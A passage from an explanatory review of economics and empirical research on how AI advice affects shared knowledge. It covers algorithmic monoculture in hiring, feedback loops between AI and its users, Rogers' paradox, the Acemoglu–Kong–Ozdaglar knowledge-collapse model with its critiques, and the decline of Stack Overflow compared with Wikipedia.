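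The losses in their examples are small. In one, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower than with human recruiters. In another, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The harm arises when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the recruiters and disappears when it is much better. With one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm causes no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

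*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested the theory by simulating job markets with real résumés and job descriptions. Among the markets that used AI, the applicants people rated best were least likely to be hired when every firm used the same model. But firms did best when each used one of the newest models, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who were hired got employers they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

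There is stronger evidence that monoculture shuts out the same people everywhere. In the same simulations, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a language model it picked at random, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable.

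*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to jobs, and it also made their decisions more alike. The share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Better matching probably explains part of the rise, but the post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction.

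Kleinberg and Raghavan's loss doesn't carry over directly to medical advice, because doctors don't compete to prescribe a tablet the way firms compete to hire a person. But nobody discovers the benefits of a treatment that no doctor tries, just as a candidate whom every employer rejects never gets the chance to show that the algorithm was wrong.

What people can learn from rejections also depends on how much of the record they see. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models customers whose AI agents investigate firms, such as caterers, before buying, and who see feedback from earlier customers. Making the same checks cheaper always improved what customers collectively learned in the long run. But letting agents check more details could make learning worse if later customers saw only whether a caterer had passed or failed overall.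 A caterer who was fully booked then looked the same as one who couldn't cater for an allergy, and customers sometimes gave up on good firms too early. In a version of the model where one fee covered all the checks, reporting each check's result removed this problem.

### When the AI learns from the people it advises

The discussion so far has treated the AI's accuracy as fixed, but real systems learn from what people write, which increasingly includes what an AI has told them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback loop.

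Each person starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown quantity. In every later period she replaces her belief with a weighted average of her neighbours' beliefs and the AI's latest answer. The AI in turn updates its answer from everybody's current beliefs:

person's new belief = (1 − β) × average of neighbours' beliefs + β × AI's answer

AI's new answer = ρ × AI's old answer + (1 − ρ) × average of people's beliefs

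Here β is how much the person relies on the AI, and a low ρ means the AI retrains fast. Both averages are weighted, and the weights in the AI's average represent how much of its training data comes from each group. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and the learning gap is the distance between that belief and the unweighted average of all the original evidence, which is the best estimate anyone could have made.

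Even without AI, there can be a gap between the influence a group's evidence should have and the influence it does have. Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority, and any two people in the same group are five times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups. The majority holds two-thirds of the evidence, so its evidence should have 67% of the influence on the final belief. It actually has 76%, because majority members mostly hear one another repeat it.

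Now add an AI that trains on the two groups in proportion to their size. Applying the model's equations to this invented society gives the majority the following influence:

| Reliance on the AI | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups 30% | 71% | 68% |
| Majority 90%, minority 10% | 63% | 66% |
| Majority 10%, minority 90% | 78% | 71% |

The slow AI brings the figure closer to 67% in all three cases. The fast AI does so in the first two but moves it further away in the third. In that case, people in the majority listen mostly to each other, while people in the minority give up their own views for the AI's answer. The fast AI soon reflects a population in which the majority's evidence already has too much influence, whereas the slow AI still carries the minority's original evidence and keeps feeding it back.

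Acemoglu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They asked whether any choice of training weights would reduce the learning gap across a range of societies, from moderately to highly segregated and with any pattern of reliance on the AI. Some weights do if the AI retrains more slowly than a certain threshold, but practically none do if it retrains faster. A fast AI can still help in a given society, but its designers need to know that society's structure to choose the weights safely.

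Giving the minority extra weight is not a reliable remedy either. When both groups rely on the AI equally and only lightly, it helps at intermediate levels of segregation, but it overcorrects when the groups are well mixed and also does harm when they hardly talk to each other.

Specialised AIs do better than a general one in this model. Suppose there are two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one of them, the way a local health service knows its own patients. If a separate AI for each topic trains only on the group that has evidence about it, the learning gap on both topics is smaller than without any AI. Replacing the two with a single general AI, which uses the same training weights for both topics, makes learning worse on at least one. Much of this advantage comes from assuming that the designers know which group has the evidence and that each group relies on the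 AI for its own topic more than the other group does.

The people in the model are not fully rational, because they mechanically average the opinions they hear (economists call this DeGroot learning). A rational person would realise that the AI's answer already contained her neighbours' opinions and avoid counting them twice. Everyone also receives evidence only once and without effort, so we cannot use the model to learn whether the AI makes people investigate less. Slow retraining looks good partly because the first AI learns from what people believed before they talked to one another, and because the truth never changes.

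Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, used a similar loop to study whether errors die out or grow. In each period, people discard a fraction δ of the errors circulating, by checking or forgetting them. They get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another, and conversation multiplies errors by a factor α. Without filtering of AI output, their equations imply that errors die out only if (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] is below 1. If people get 30% of their information from AI and conversation multiplies errors by 1.5, discarding 20% of errors gives 1.08, so errors grow, while discarding 30% gives 0.95, so they die out. Retraining speed does not appear in this condition, so slower retraining can delay the growth of errors but cannot prevent it.

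### Why cheap answers may leave people no better off

An AI that retrains slowly will be out of date if the world changes. The anthropologist Alan Rogers studied a similar problem in 1988. In his model, people can either work out the best way to behave, which takes effort, or copy someone else, which takes none. A copy is right only if the other person was right and conditions haven't changed since. When few people copy, copying is the better choice, because most of the people they copy have worked things out for themselves. As copying spreads, more copies are copies of copies, and more of them are out of date. It stops spreading when copiers do only as well as the people who work things out for themselves. Those people do no better than they did before anyone copied, so now nobody does. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. Imitation spreads because it benefits each person who adopts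 it, yet it eventually leaves people no better off on average.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) works out a version with AI. Suppose a person gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 0.3 points for finding it out, and loses nothing for asking the AI. 5% of facts change between one AI model and the next. Each model learns from what people write, and people who asked the previous model write down its answers.

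Before the AI exists, everyone finds answers themselves, for a payoff of 0.7. The first model is right 95% of the time, so people switch to asking it. As they do, less of what they write is new, and later models become less accurate. Switching stops when the AI is right 70% of the time, because asking it and finding the answer oneself then both have a payoff of 0.7. By then, only 12% of people still find answers themselves. The average payoff is the same as before the AI, because the effort people save exactly offsets the extra mistakes, but the share of right answers has fallen from 100% to 74%.

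According to Le's equations, a planner could raise the average payoff to its maximum, about 0.81, by having 38% of people find things out for themselves. Too few people choose to do this on their own, because their work makes the next model more accurate for those who ask it but they get nothing in return. This is an information externality, like the missing checks among the clinics.

The paradox weakens when some people find it easier than others to learn things for themselves. If doing so lowers a person's payoff by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and the AI writes 30% of its training text, the average payoff rises to 0.84. The gains go to people who find learning hard, while those who find it easy keep doing it and supply the new information. Easy checking also helps: if testing the AI's answer lowers the payoff by 0.05, and people look into the matter themselves only when the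 answer fails, the average payoff is 0.93. These results come from equations and simulations, and nobody has yet tested them on real users.

Le tested whether AI models pass on outdated facts, using a small language model from 2022 and 2,000 fictional people who moved between cities. Le trained each version of the model partly on text written by the previous one. When 40% of the people moved between versions and 30% of the training text was new, these versions named a former city for 21% of the people. Comparison versions trained only on new text did so for at most 3%.

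*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) had already simulated the paradox with AI. The simulated people could learn alone, copy another person, or copy an AI that matched the average knowledge of the whole population. The AI did not raise the population's average knowledge in the long run, even when copying people became harder or less reliable. Updating the AI more often helped only up to a point, but updating it too rarely did harm, especially in a fast-changing world.

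They then tried several remedies. Withdrawing the AI whenever it was expected to be less reliable than learning alone reduced people's use of it but did not improve their average knowledge. Average knowledge did improve when people could reject a particular answer and learn for themselves. This is harder in practice than in the simulation, which assumes that people always recognise a wrong answer and do so without effort.

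Average knowledge also rose substantially when the AI could investigate the world itself with few resources and a high success rate. Rogers' paradox depends on all new information coming from people, which is no longer the case when an AI tests its own code or runs experiments. But when the AI's investigations often went wrong, they lowered average knowledge unless people could reject its answers.

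In another simulation, each use of the AI cut a person's chance of learning successfully alone by a tenth. Average knowledge then fell below the level people reached when they could reject answers and kept their skills. When people could also learn from other people, which took more resources but didn't reduce their chance of learning alone, they gradually switched to that and average knowledge stayed high.

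## Can accurate AI advice erode the general knowledge it depends on?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how accurate AI advice can erode general knowledge, even if the advice never gets worse. People who get accurate advice about their own cases put less effort into learning, and so produce less of the general knowledge that makes the advice useful. In this model, a sufficiently accurate AI leaves later generations worse off than if it had never existed. An AI that learns from the people it advises can also damage what they know by passing on errors or outdated facts.

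They use "knowledge collapse" for the extreme case, in which general knowledge falls to zero. An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used the phrase for a narrowing of knowledge, in which people who rely on language models may lose sight of unusual answers because the models favour typical ones.

### Why learning for oneself helps others

A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as how one patient is responding to treatment. The model represents each kind as a number she has to estimate, with the general number shared by everyone and the specific one particular to her. An estimate counts as right if it is off by less than 1. In the main version, getting the specific number right is worth nothing unless the general one is right too, so the two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each makes the other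 more valuable.

When a doctor works out why a treatment is failing, she learns mainly about her patient, but also a little about the disease. What she learns about the disease adds to the shared knowledge that the next generation inherits. So many people contribute to this knowledge that her share makes no noticeable difference, and she won't be there to use it. She therefore considers only her own patient when deciding how hard to work, which makes the benefit to later doctors an externality.

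The AI in the main version gives her information only about her patient. Acemoglu and colleagues reason that textbooks, the internet and older tools already spread general knowledge well, and that the promise of AI agents is advice tailored to one person's case. Such advice substitutes for her effort because it gives her the information she was working to get. More general knowledge instead leads her to work harder, because it makes knowing about the patient more useful.

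General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. If X is its precision now and E is the precision of the new public evidence, the precision X′ that the next generation inherits satisfies

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + drift variance

The new evidence raises the precision from X to X + E. The variance is then 1/(X + E), and changes in the world add a fixed amount to it.

### What a very good adviser does in the long run

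Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting both estimates right adds 1 to a person's payoff and making effort e subtracts e²/2. A generation whose members each make effort e produces public evidence with precision 10e. The drift variance is 0.5. Without effort or AI, a person knows her own case with precision 1. Her effort adds e to that, and the AI adds its own precision, a.

An estimate with precision p is right if a normally distributed error of that precision is smaller than 1. The chance of this, written G(p), is 68% for a precision of 1, 84% for 2 and 95% for 4. A person's expected payoff, or welfare, is then

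G(X) × G(1 + e + a) − e²/2

She cannot change X, so she increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it gained her:

e = G(X) × g(1 + e + a)

Here g, the slope of G, is how much a little more precision improves her chance of being right. It gets smaller as precision rises, which is why good advice discourages effort.

Without AI, effort settles at 0.149. Each generation inherits general knowledge with precision 1.14 and adds evidence with precision 1.49, raising the total to 2.63. Changes in the world then lower it back to 1.14 for the next generation. People get the general estimate right 71% of the time, the specific one 72%, and both 51%. Welfare, net of effort, is 0.50.

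Now an AI with precision 4 becomes available. The first generation to use it gets the specific estimate right 97% of the time. More effort would barely improve on that, so people cut their effort by 93%, and welfare rises to 0.70. But they add only 0.10 to the precision of general knowledge, whereas their predecessors added 1.49. The next four generations have welfare of 0.60, 0.55, 0.51 and 0.49, so the fifth generation with AI is worse off than people were without it. In the long run, the precision of general knowledge falls to 0.32 and welfare to 0.42.

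| AI's precision | Welfare of first generation | Long-run X | General estimate right | Specific estimate right | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.500 | 1.14 | 71% | 72% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.604 | 0.85 | 64% | 85% | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.655 | 0.63 | 57% | 92% | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.696 | 0.32 | 43% | 97% | 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.713 | 0.04 | 16% | over 99% | 0.156 |

The first generation always gains from a better AI. Later generations do best when the AI's precision is slightly above 1, and they are worse off than with no AI once precision exceeds about 2.6.

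The loss comes entirely from people reducing their effort. If everyone had kept working as hard as before, the AI with precision 4 would have raised long-run welfare to 0.69. People were making too little effort even before the AI was introduced. A planner who cared about future generations would have asked for an effort of about 0.29, nearly twice what people chose.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that long-run welfare has a single peak like this one whenever people start with at least a little knowledge of their own cases (a precision of 0.41 or more). The peak can be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI of this kind does harm in the long run. They explain that the harm eventually outweighs the benefit because making already accurate advice more accurate adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm when less of it remains.

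### How knowledge gets stuck at zero

In this example, general knowledge always settles at some positive level, and it would recover if the AI disappeared. Whether this holds in general depends on the effort elasticity, which is the percentage change in learning effort when the reward for effort changes by one per cent. The elasticity is 1 in the example, so halving the reward halves effort. If effort e costs e^α/α, the elasticity is 1/(α − 1).

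When the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can get trapped at zero. An elasticity of 4 means that cutting the reward by 10% reduces effort by about a third, and halving it reduces effort by 94%.

To see where the 4 comes from, suppose general knowledge is already poor and its precision then falls to a hundredth of what it was. Two quantities change:

- The new evidence needed to keep knowledge from shrinking further falls to 1/10,000 of what it was. It is roughly the drift variance times X², because a change in the world makes little difference to an estimate that was already very vague.
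- The reward for effort falls to a tenth, because the chance of getting the general estimate right is roughly proportional to √X when X is small.

With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to (1/10)⁴, or 1/10,000, which matches the fall in the effort needed. With an elasticity of 3, it falls only to 1/1,000. Effort then falls more slowly than the need for it as knowledge shrinks, and at some point knowledge starts to recover. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 1/100,000, so knowledge shrinks further and reduces effort again.

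When the elasticity is above 4, whether general knowledge collapses depends on the AI's precision and on how much general knowledge society starts with. If precision is below a critical level, general knowledge can settle at either a high level or zero. It reaches the high level if it starts above a threshold between the two, and falls to zero if it starts below. A more precise AI raises the threshold and lowers the high level. The two meet at the critical precision, and beyond it general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point.

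Even a weak AI can erode general knowledge in this model. Suppose the elasticity of effort is 5. People then make very little effort, so suppose also that each unit of effort produces a thousand times as much public evidence as before. Without AI, general knowledge settles at a precision of 1.15 if it starts above 0.04. With an AI whose precision is 0.1, it settles at 0.73 and has to start above 0.13. If the AI's precision is above about 0.14, a seventh of the precision people have about their own cases for free, the AI destroys general knowledge completely.

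Just below the critical level, a better AI leaves people knowing less about their own cases, because they lose more knowledge by cutting their own effort than they gain from the AI. Once a collapse has begun, making the AI less accurate may not reverse it, since knowledge may already be below the new threshold. The paper therefore proposes starting its cap on AI accuracy with a temporary suspension.

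The Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work, the MIT centre that published the paper, says in a summary that AI erodes but does not eliminate collective knowledge in professions with mandatory training, where effort is less elastic. This is right for any given AI, but nearly all of the knowledge can still be lost. In the first example, where the elasticity was 1, an AI with precision 10 cut long-run welfare by more than two-thirds.

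### Why better pooling helps

Pooling more people's evidence in the same common stock raises welfare at the high level, whatever the elasticity. People then inherit more general knowledge, which helps them directly and gives them a reason to learn more about their own cases. Where there is a trap, better pooling also lowers the tipping threshold. If pooling in the first example were twice as good, so that effort e produced public evidence of 20e, long-run welfare with the precision-4 AI would rise from 0.42 to 0.50, making up for nearly all of the loss.

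Better pooling has diminishing returns, though. As pooling improves, the critical precision and the best precision grow only logarithmically, so each tenfold improvement eventually adds about the same amount to the AI accuracy that a society can tolerate. The best precision approaches a fixed fraction of the critical precision, 1/α, which is 83% when the elasticity is 5, so a planner would keep AI precision safely below the point of collapse.

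In this model, pooling counts every contribution once and at its proper weight. AI may not pool knowledge that well. In Acemoglu and colleagues' *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, an AI that retrained quickly on people's beliefs could not reliably bring those beliefs closer to the truth. Markets may not pool knowledge well either. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that markets reward information a firm can keep private and sell, such as predictions about individuals, much more than checking, replication and public reasoning. Fetzer wants universities, public agencies and communities of validators to look after shared knowledge, but does not estimate how much they would need to do.

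In the paper's first extension, the AI also improves pooling, which grows exponentially with the AI's precision. Long-run general knowledge still falls to zero as the AI becomes ever more precise, unless pooling grows fast enough. Each additional unit of AI precision would have to multiply pooling by about 1.65 with an elasticity of 1, and by about 12 with an elasticity of 5. Above these rates, the theorem no longer applies, and a more accurate AI may help in the long run too.

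### How much depends on the assumptions

In the first example, an AI with precision 4 looked harmful. The table below shows long-run welfare recalculated from the model's equations, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change to the example | Without AI | With an AI of precision 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Effort hardly responds to rewards (elasticity 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| The drift variance is a tenth as large | 0.69 | 0.75 |
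| Getting only the specific estimate right is worth 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| One person in ten keeps working as hard as before the AI | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| The AI supplies a tenth as much public evidence as people used to | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Each change alone removes the harm, though in the first three cases a much more precise AI would still do harm eventually. In the last two, no AI of any precision makes long-run outcomes worse than having no AI, although the most precise AI still isn't the best.

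Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice is useless without general knowledge, and defend this with the example of a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but cannot treat them without understanding the disease. The assumption fits someone who receives an instruction less well than someone who has to interpret evidence. A patient can benefit from the right tablet without knowing how it works, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves imagine AI agents that trade on a user's behalf. If knowing one's own case has any value without general knowledge, people keep making some effort to learn even when general knowledge is at zero, so general knowledge cannot stay at zero.

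The model keeps the AI's precision fixed as general knowledge falls, so it does not represent an AI whose instructions also depend on that knowledge. One could argue that real instructions do, because an AI trained on what people know cannot advise them about a disease nobody understands. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, the most detailed published critique, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) regard worsening AI advice as the model's most distinctive prediction and suggest looking for it. But in the original equations the advice stays just as accurate while people's decisions get worse, so finding that the advice had not worsened would not refute them.

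In other models, the AI gets worse. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026), people can do a task themselves, use AI or do nothing, and the AI deteriorates as it trains on its own output. Le notes that welfare in this model can fall below its level before AI. It falls because the AI gets worse with use, whereas in the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar it falls because the AI is too accurate. Deterioration may also limit the damage. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) predicts that AI will displace workers at first but that some of them will return as the quality of the AI's data declines. If the AI's precision is fixed, people never have that reason to start learning again.

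People in the model are identical and live for one period, so none of them is a teacher or a veteran. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins compares the missing teachers and veterans to the grandmothers who, according to the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, helped human children survive. Experienced experts produce general knowledge as their main work, for the sake of their apprentices and their reputations, so they still have a reason to produce it when AI solves individual cases. Robbins points out that a few such people would supply a steady flow of public evidence, which would keep general knowledge from ever falling to zero.

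The table suggests this objection is strong. One person in ten would be enough to turn the loss into a gain, because the first bits of evidence about a poorly understood subject are worth the most. But those experts spent decades learning to reach that position. If AI discourages today's beginners, there may be nobody to replace the experts when they retire. A model whose people live for only one period can't show whether that happens.

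**Can AI add general knowledge itself?** The model assumes that it cannot add any, which Kallel and El Louadi call the model's most vulnerable assumption. They cite AlphaFold, an AI whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. The paper's second extension allows for such contributions by adding a fixed amount of AI-made evidence to E in every generation, which keeps general knowledge above zero. A more precise AI still lowers general knowledge, but only because the extension holds the AI's discoveries constant while its advice improves. Progress in AI would probably increase both, especially in fields such as mathematics where machines can check their own results.

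How much the AI would have to contribute depends on whether the goal is to preserve general knowledge or people's welfare. To keep the precision of general knowledge at 1.14, the precision-4 AI in the example would have to supply 93% of the evidence that people used to produce. It would have to supply only 5% to keep people as well off as they were without it. The Stone Center warns that public knowledge will still erode unless AI's contributions are very strong. The 93% figure is consistent with that warning, but the example also shows that people can be better off with less general knowledge if the advice they get is good enough.

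AI can also help people share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi mention a clinician who uses it to turn a difficult case into a publishable report. This has the same effect as better pooling, because each hour of effort produces more public evidence. They add that the model can only record losses in existing kinds of knowledge. It leaves out new skills, such as judging and directing AI, which may partly replace those that people lose. They leave open whether these skills would adequately make up for the loss.

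**Does general knowledge go out of date?** The common number in the model drifts at random and without limit, so people who stopped learning would eventually know nothing about it. This assumption fits financial products better than anatomy. If the number tended to return to a long-run average, people could always use that average as an estimate, and the precision of general knowledge would never reach zero. The table shows that in a field that changes slowly enough, even the AI with precision 4 is beneficial.

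**Must learning about one's own case produce general knowledge?** In the paper's third extension, public evidence is proportional to e^β instead of e, where e is effort. If β is ½, a 10% fall in effort reduces public evidence by only about 5%. A trap requires an elasticity above 4/β, so the threshold rises from 4 to 8 in this case. If β is zero, public evidence doesn't depend on effort, so AI cannot reduce it by discouraging effort. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this extension as letting people choose the direction of their learning, but in the equations each person still chooses only how hard to work. A doctor in the model can't respond to good AI advice by spending the time it saves her on research into the disease. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if people generally did this, the mechanism would fail.

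**How elastic is effort in practice?** Nobody has measured the elasticity that the model depends on. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences, liability and reputations give them reasons to keep learning, and higher where people learn only to finish a task and nobody monitors them. The threshold of 4 would change under a different scoring rule, because it comes partly from counting an estimate as right whenever it is off by less than 1.

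They propose to compare teams, firms or regions that received AI assistants at different times, and to count contributions to public repositories, documentation and published explanations. The study should distinguish contributors who do less from those who leave, and people who stop reasoning in public from those who move to private channels. As they acknowledge, it would capture only the short-run response, while collapse depends on what people do after norms and institutions have adapted.

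It would also measure how effort responds to AI, whereas the threshold of 4 refers to how effort responds to its reward. In the first example, the elasticity was only 1, but people cut their effort by 93% when the AI arrived because it reduced the reward for effort by about as much. A large drop in learning after people start using AI is therefore not evidence of a trap unless one also knows how much less they gain from learning.

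## Are people contributing less to shared knowledge?

In the knowledge-collapse model, people who get good AI advice learn less for themselves and so add less to shared knowledge. Researchers have mostly looked for this effect on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, because programmers took up AI early and the forum keeps a dated record of every question and answer. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead gets an answer in a private chat, where the next person with the same problem can't find it.

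### The first six months

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites between January 2022 and May 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Two of the sites, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese forum Segmentfault, served countries where ChatGPT was not officially available. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change on these four sites from the change on Stack Overflow, so that anything affecting all five equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. This assumes that, without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would have kept moving in step with the other sites, as it had before.

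Posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the comparison sites over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25% towards the end. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, because some users of the comparison sites probably turned to ChatGPT too. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, but the statistical evidence for that fall was weaker.

The missing posts weren't mainly bad ones. The share of questions with more votes against than for stayed flat, and the votes a typical post received didn't detectably change. Posts fell by about 15% among people who had written more than 100 before and by about 22% among those who had written between one and 100, but first-time posts fell by only 8%. Experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, perhaps because a smaller audience meant less recognition. But *The consequences of generative AI for online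 knowledge communities*, which used a different method, found a sharp fall among new users, so it is unclear who left first.

### How far posting has fallen since

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could not extend their comparison beyond May 2023 because good AI models became available in Russia and China and got better at mathematics, so no unaffected sites were left to compare with. For later years we can only compare Stack Overflow with its own past. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), an article on a marketing-news site, gives counts from the forum's public database. Annual questions were already falling by about 141,000 a year between 2016 and 2022. The table compares the actual numbers with what they would have been if that decline had continued.

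| Year | Questions asked | If the earlier decline had continued | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | | |
| 2023 | 789,000 | 1,195,000 | 34% |
| 2024 | 399,000 | 1,054,000 | 62% |
| 2025 | 109,000 | 912,000 | 88% |

In July 2026, programmers asked 1,442 questions, 99.3% fewer than in March 2014, the busiest month on record.

These counts leave out deleted questions, so they depend on when someone runs the query. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions for December 2024, while PPC Land's later count is 17,938. The difference is small beside the overall fall. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated that by November 2025 the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% lower than if the earlier trend had continued.

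### Why Wikipedia looks different

Wikipedia has not seen a similar decline in contributions. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT, write its own versions of about 2,200 popular and fairly new Wikipedia articles. They treated an article as replaceable if the AI's version closely resembled it. After ChatGPT's release, replaceable articles less than six months old received about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the other articles. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance. The study found no clear effect on edits to older articles.

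Even the small difference in edits arose mostly because edits to the other articles increased, while edits to replaceable ones hardly changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it probably did worst on articles about later news. A busy year for news could therefore have produced a similar gap.

Studies of Wikipedia as a whole also show little effect. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) estimated that the English edition had 8% more visitors after ChatGPT's release. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, analysed nearly 25 years of edits to the English edition and found little evidence that AI had changed existing trends, including that a shrinking core of editors does more and more of the work of setting and applying Wikipedia's rules.

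Stack Overflow and Wikipedia may differ because people contribute to them for different reasons. Most people who post a question on Stack Overflow want an answer, and the public record is a by-product. Once a chatbot gives them the answer, they have no reason to post. Someone who writes a Wikipedia article usually knows the subject already and wants to share it, so a chatbot doesn't remove the motive. The learning externality in the knowledge-collapse model is also a by-product of people solving their own problems, so the model fits Stack Overflow better than Wikipedia.

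Wikipedia could still lose contributors if fewer people read it, since many editors start by noticing a mistake in an article they are reading. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026) reports that new registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, although the number of edits rose by 37%. Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, says that the articles have never been better and doubts that AI is the main cause of the site's falling readership. But AI may well make the decline in readership worse. PPC Land describes an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which Google's AI summaries, when they appeared, cut clicks to other websites by 39.8%.

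### Could something other than AI explain the fall?

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of its decline to about 2014. If nothing else had changed, the number of questions should have kept falling at roughly the old rate, which would account for about a third of the fall between 2022 and 2025.

Unfriendly moderation on Stack Overflow probably contributed to the fall in combination with AI, which gave people who disliked the forum an alternative. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or marked down without explanation. But if moderation were the main cause, the fall should not depend on how much text AI had to learn from on each topic. Both del Rio-Chanona and colleagues and Han and colleagues found that the most widely used programming languages, which had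 the most such text, tended to lose the most posts. Stack Overflow also banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release, which could have reduced the number of answers but gave nobody a reason to stop asking questions.

The forum may have lost only questions of little value. Exact duplicates can't explain much of the decline, because they made up only about 3% of posts, but the idea is more plausible for routine questions in general. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders* describes a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who called a question novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, while other questions fell by 13.4%. Han and colleagues used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions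 fell from 33% of these questions before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

The number of hard and novel questions held steady at first but then fell, so the decline was not limited to routine questions. Sharma and Li's figures imply that people were asking about 43,000 novel questions a month before ChatGPT. In 2025 they asked only about 9,000 questions a month in total, so even if every one was novel, the number of novel questions fell by nearly 80%. If the Python percentages held for the whole forum, the number of advanced questions fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025. AI has become much better at hard problems since 2023, which probably helps explain why people later asked fewer hard questions too.

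### Has the knowledge moved somewhere else?

People may be learning as much as ever but recording it in private chats or company systems. If so, they should get as much done as before while discussing it less in public. In *Coding Alone*, Jiang (2026) followed about 38,000 freelance programmers from 2019 to 2025 on GitHub, a site where people publish code and comment on one another's projects. Programmers who produced more than usual in a quarter also tended to take part in more public discussion. After mid-2022, when AI coding tools were spreading, this link weakened by about 44%. Among 237 programmers who answered a survey, the timing matched when they said they had started using AI. The link also weakened more for requests for information and help with faults, which AI can easily handle, than for first contacts with strangers.

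This suggests that programmers now ask AI some of the questions they used to ask one another. It doesn't show that they discuss less in total, because the link would also weaken if AI helped them write more code while they talked as much as before. The code they publish is also a contribution, since others can read and reuse it.

If a programmer finds a fault in an AI tool and records it only in her company's files, her colleagues can still benefit. The AI's developer may also learn of it from her chat with the tool and correct the next model. But other users can't look it up, and outside experts can't use it to judge whether the tool is safe. Moving knowledge into private records is less harmful than losing it, but it still leaves the public less able to check AI. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no single platform's figures can show how much knowledge has moved and how much has disappeared.

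AI can also help people contribute more in public. A member of Korean Wikipedia built an AI tool called WikiVault, which editors use mainly to translate English articles. Song, Yoo and colleagues found in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) that only 55 editors used the tool in its first ten months, yet they produced 11.1% of the new articles and 27% of the added text. The articles were longer and attracted more readers. Other editors couldn't review them fast enough, and the community eventually limited the tool's use.

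### Why counting posts does not measure knowledge

Korean readers gained from these articles, but a translation adds little to what the world knows. It also carries over any mistakes the English editors made and their decisions about what to include. A large increase in contributions can therefore add few independent findings.

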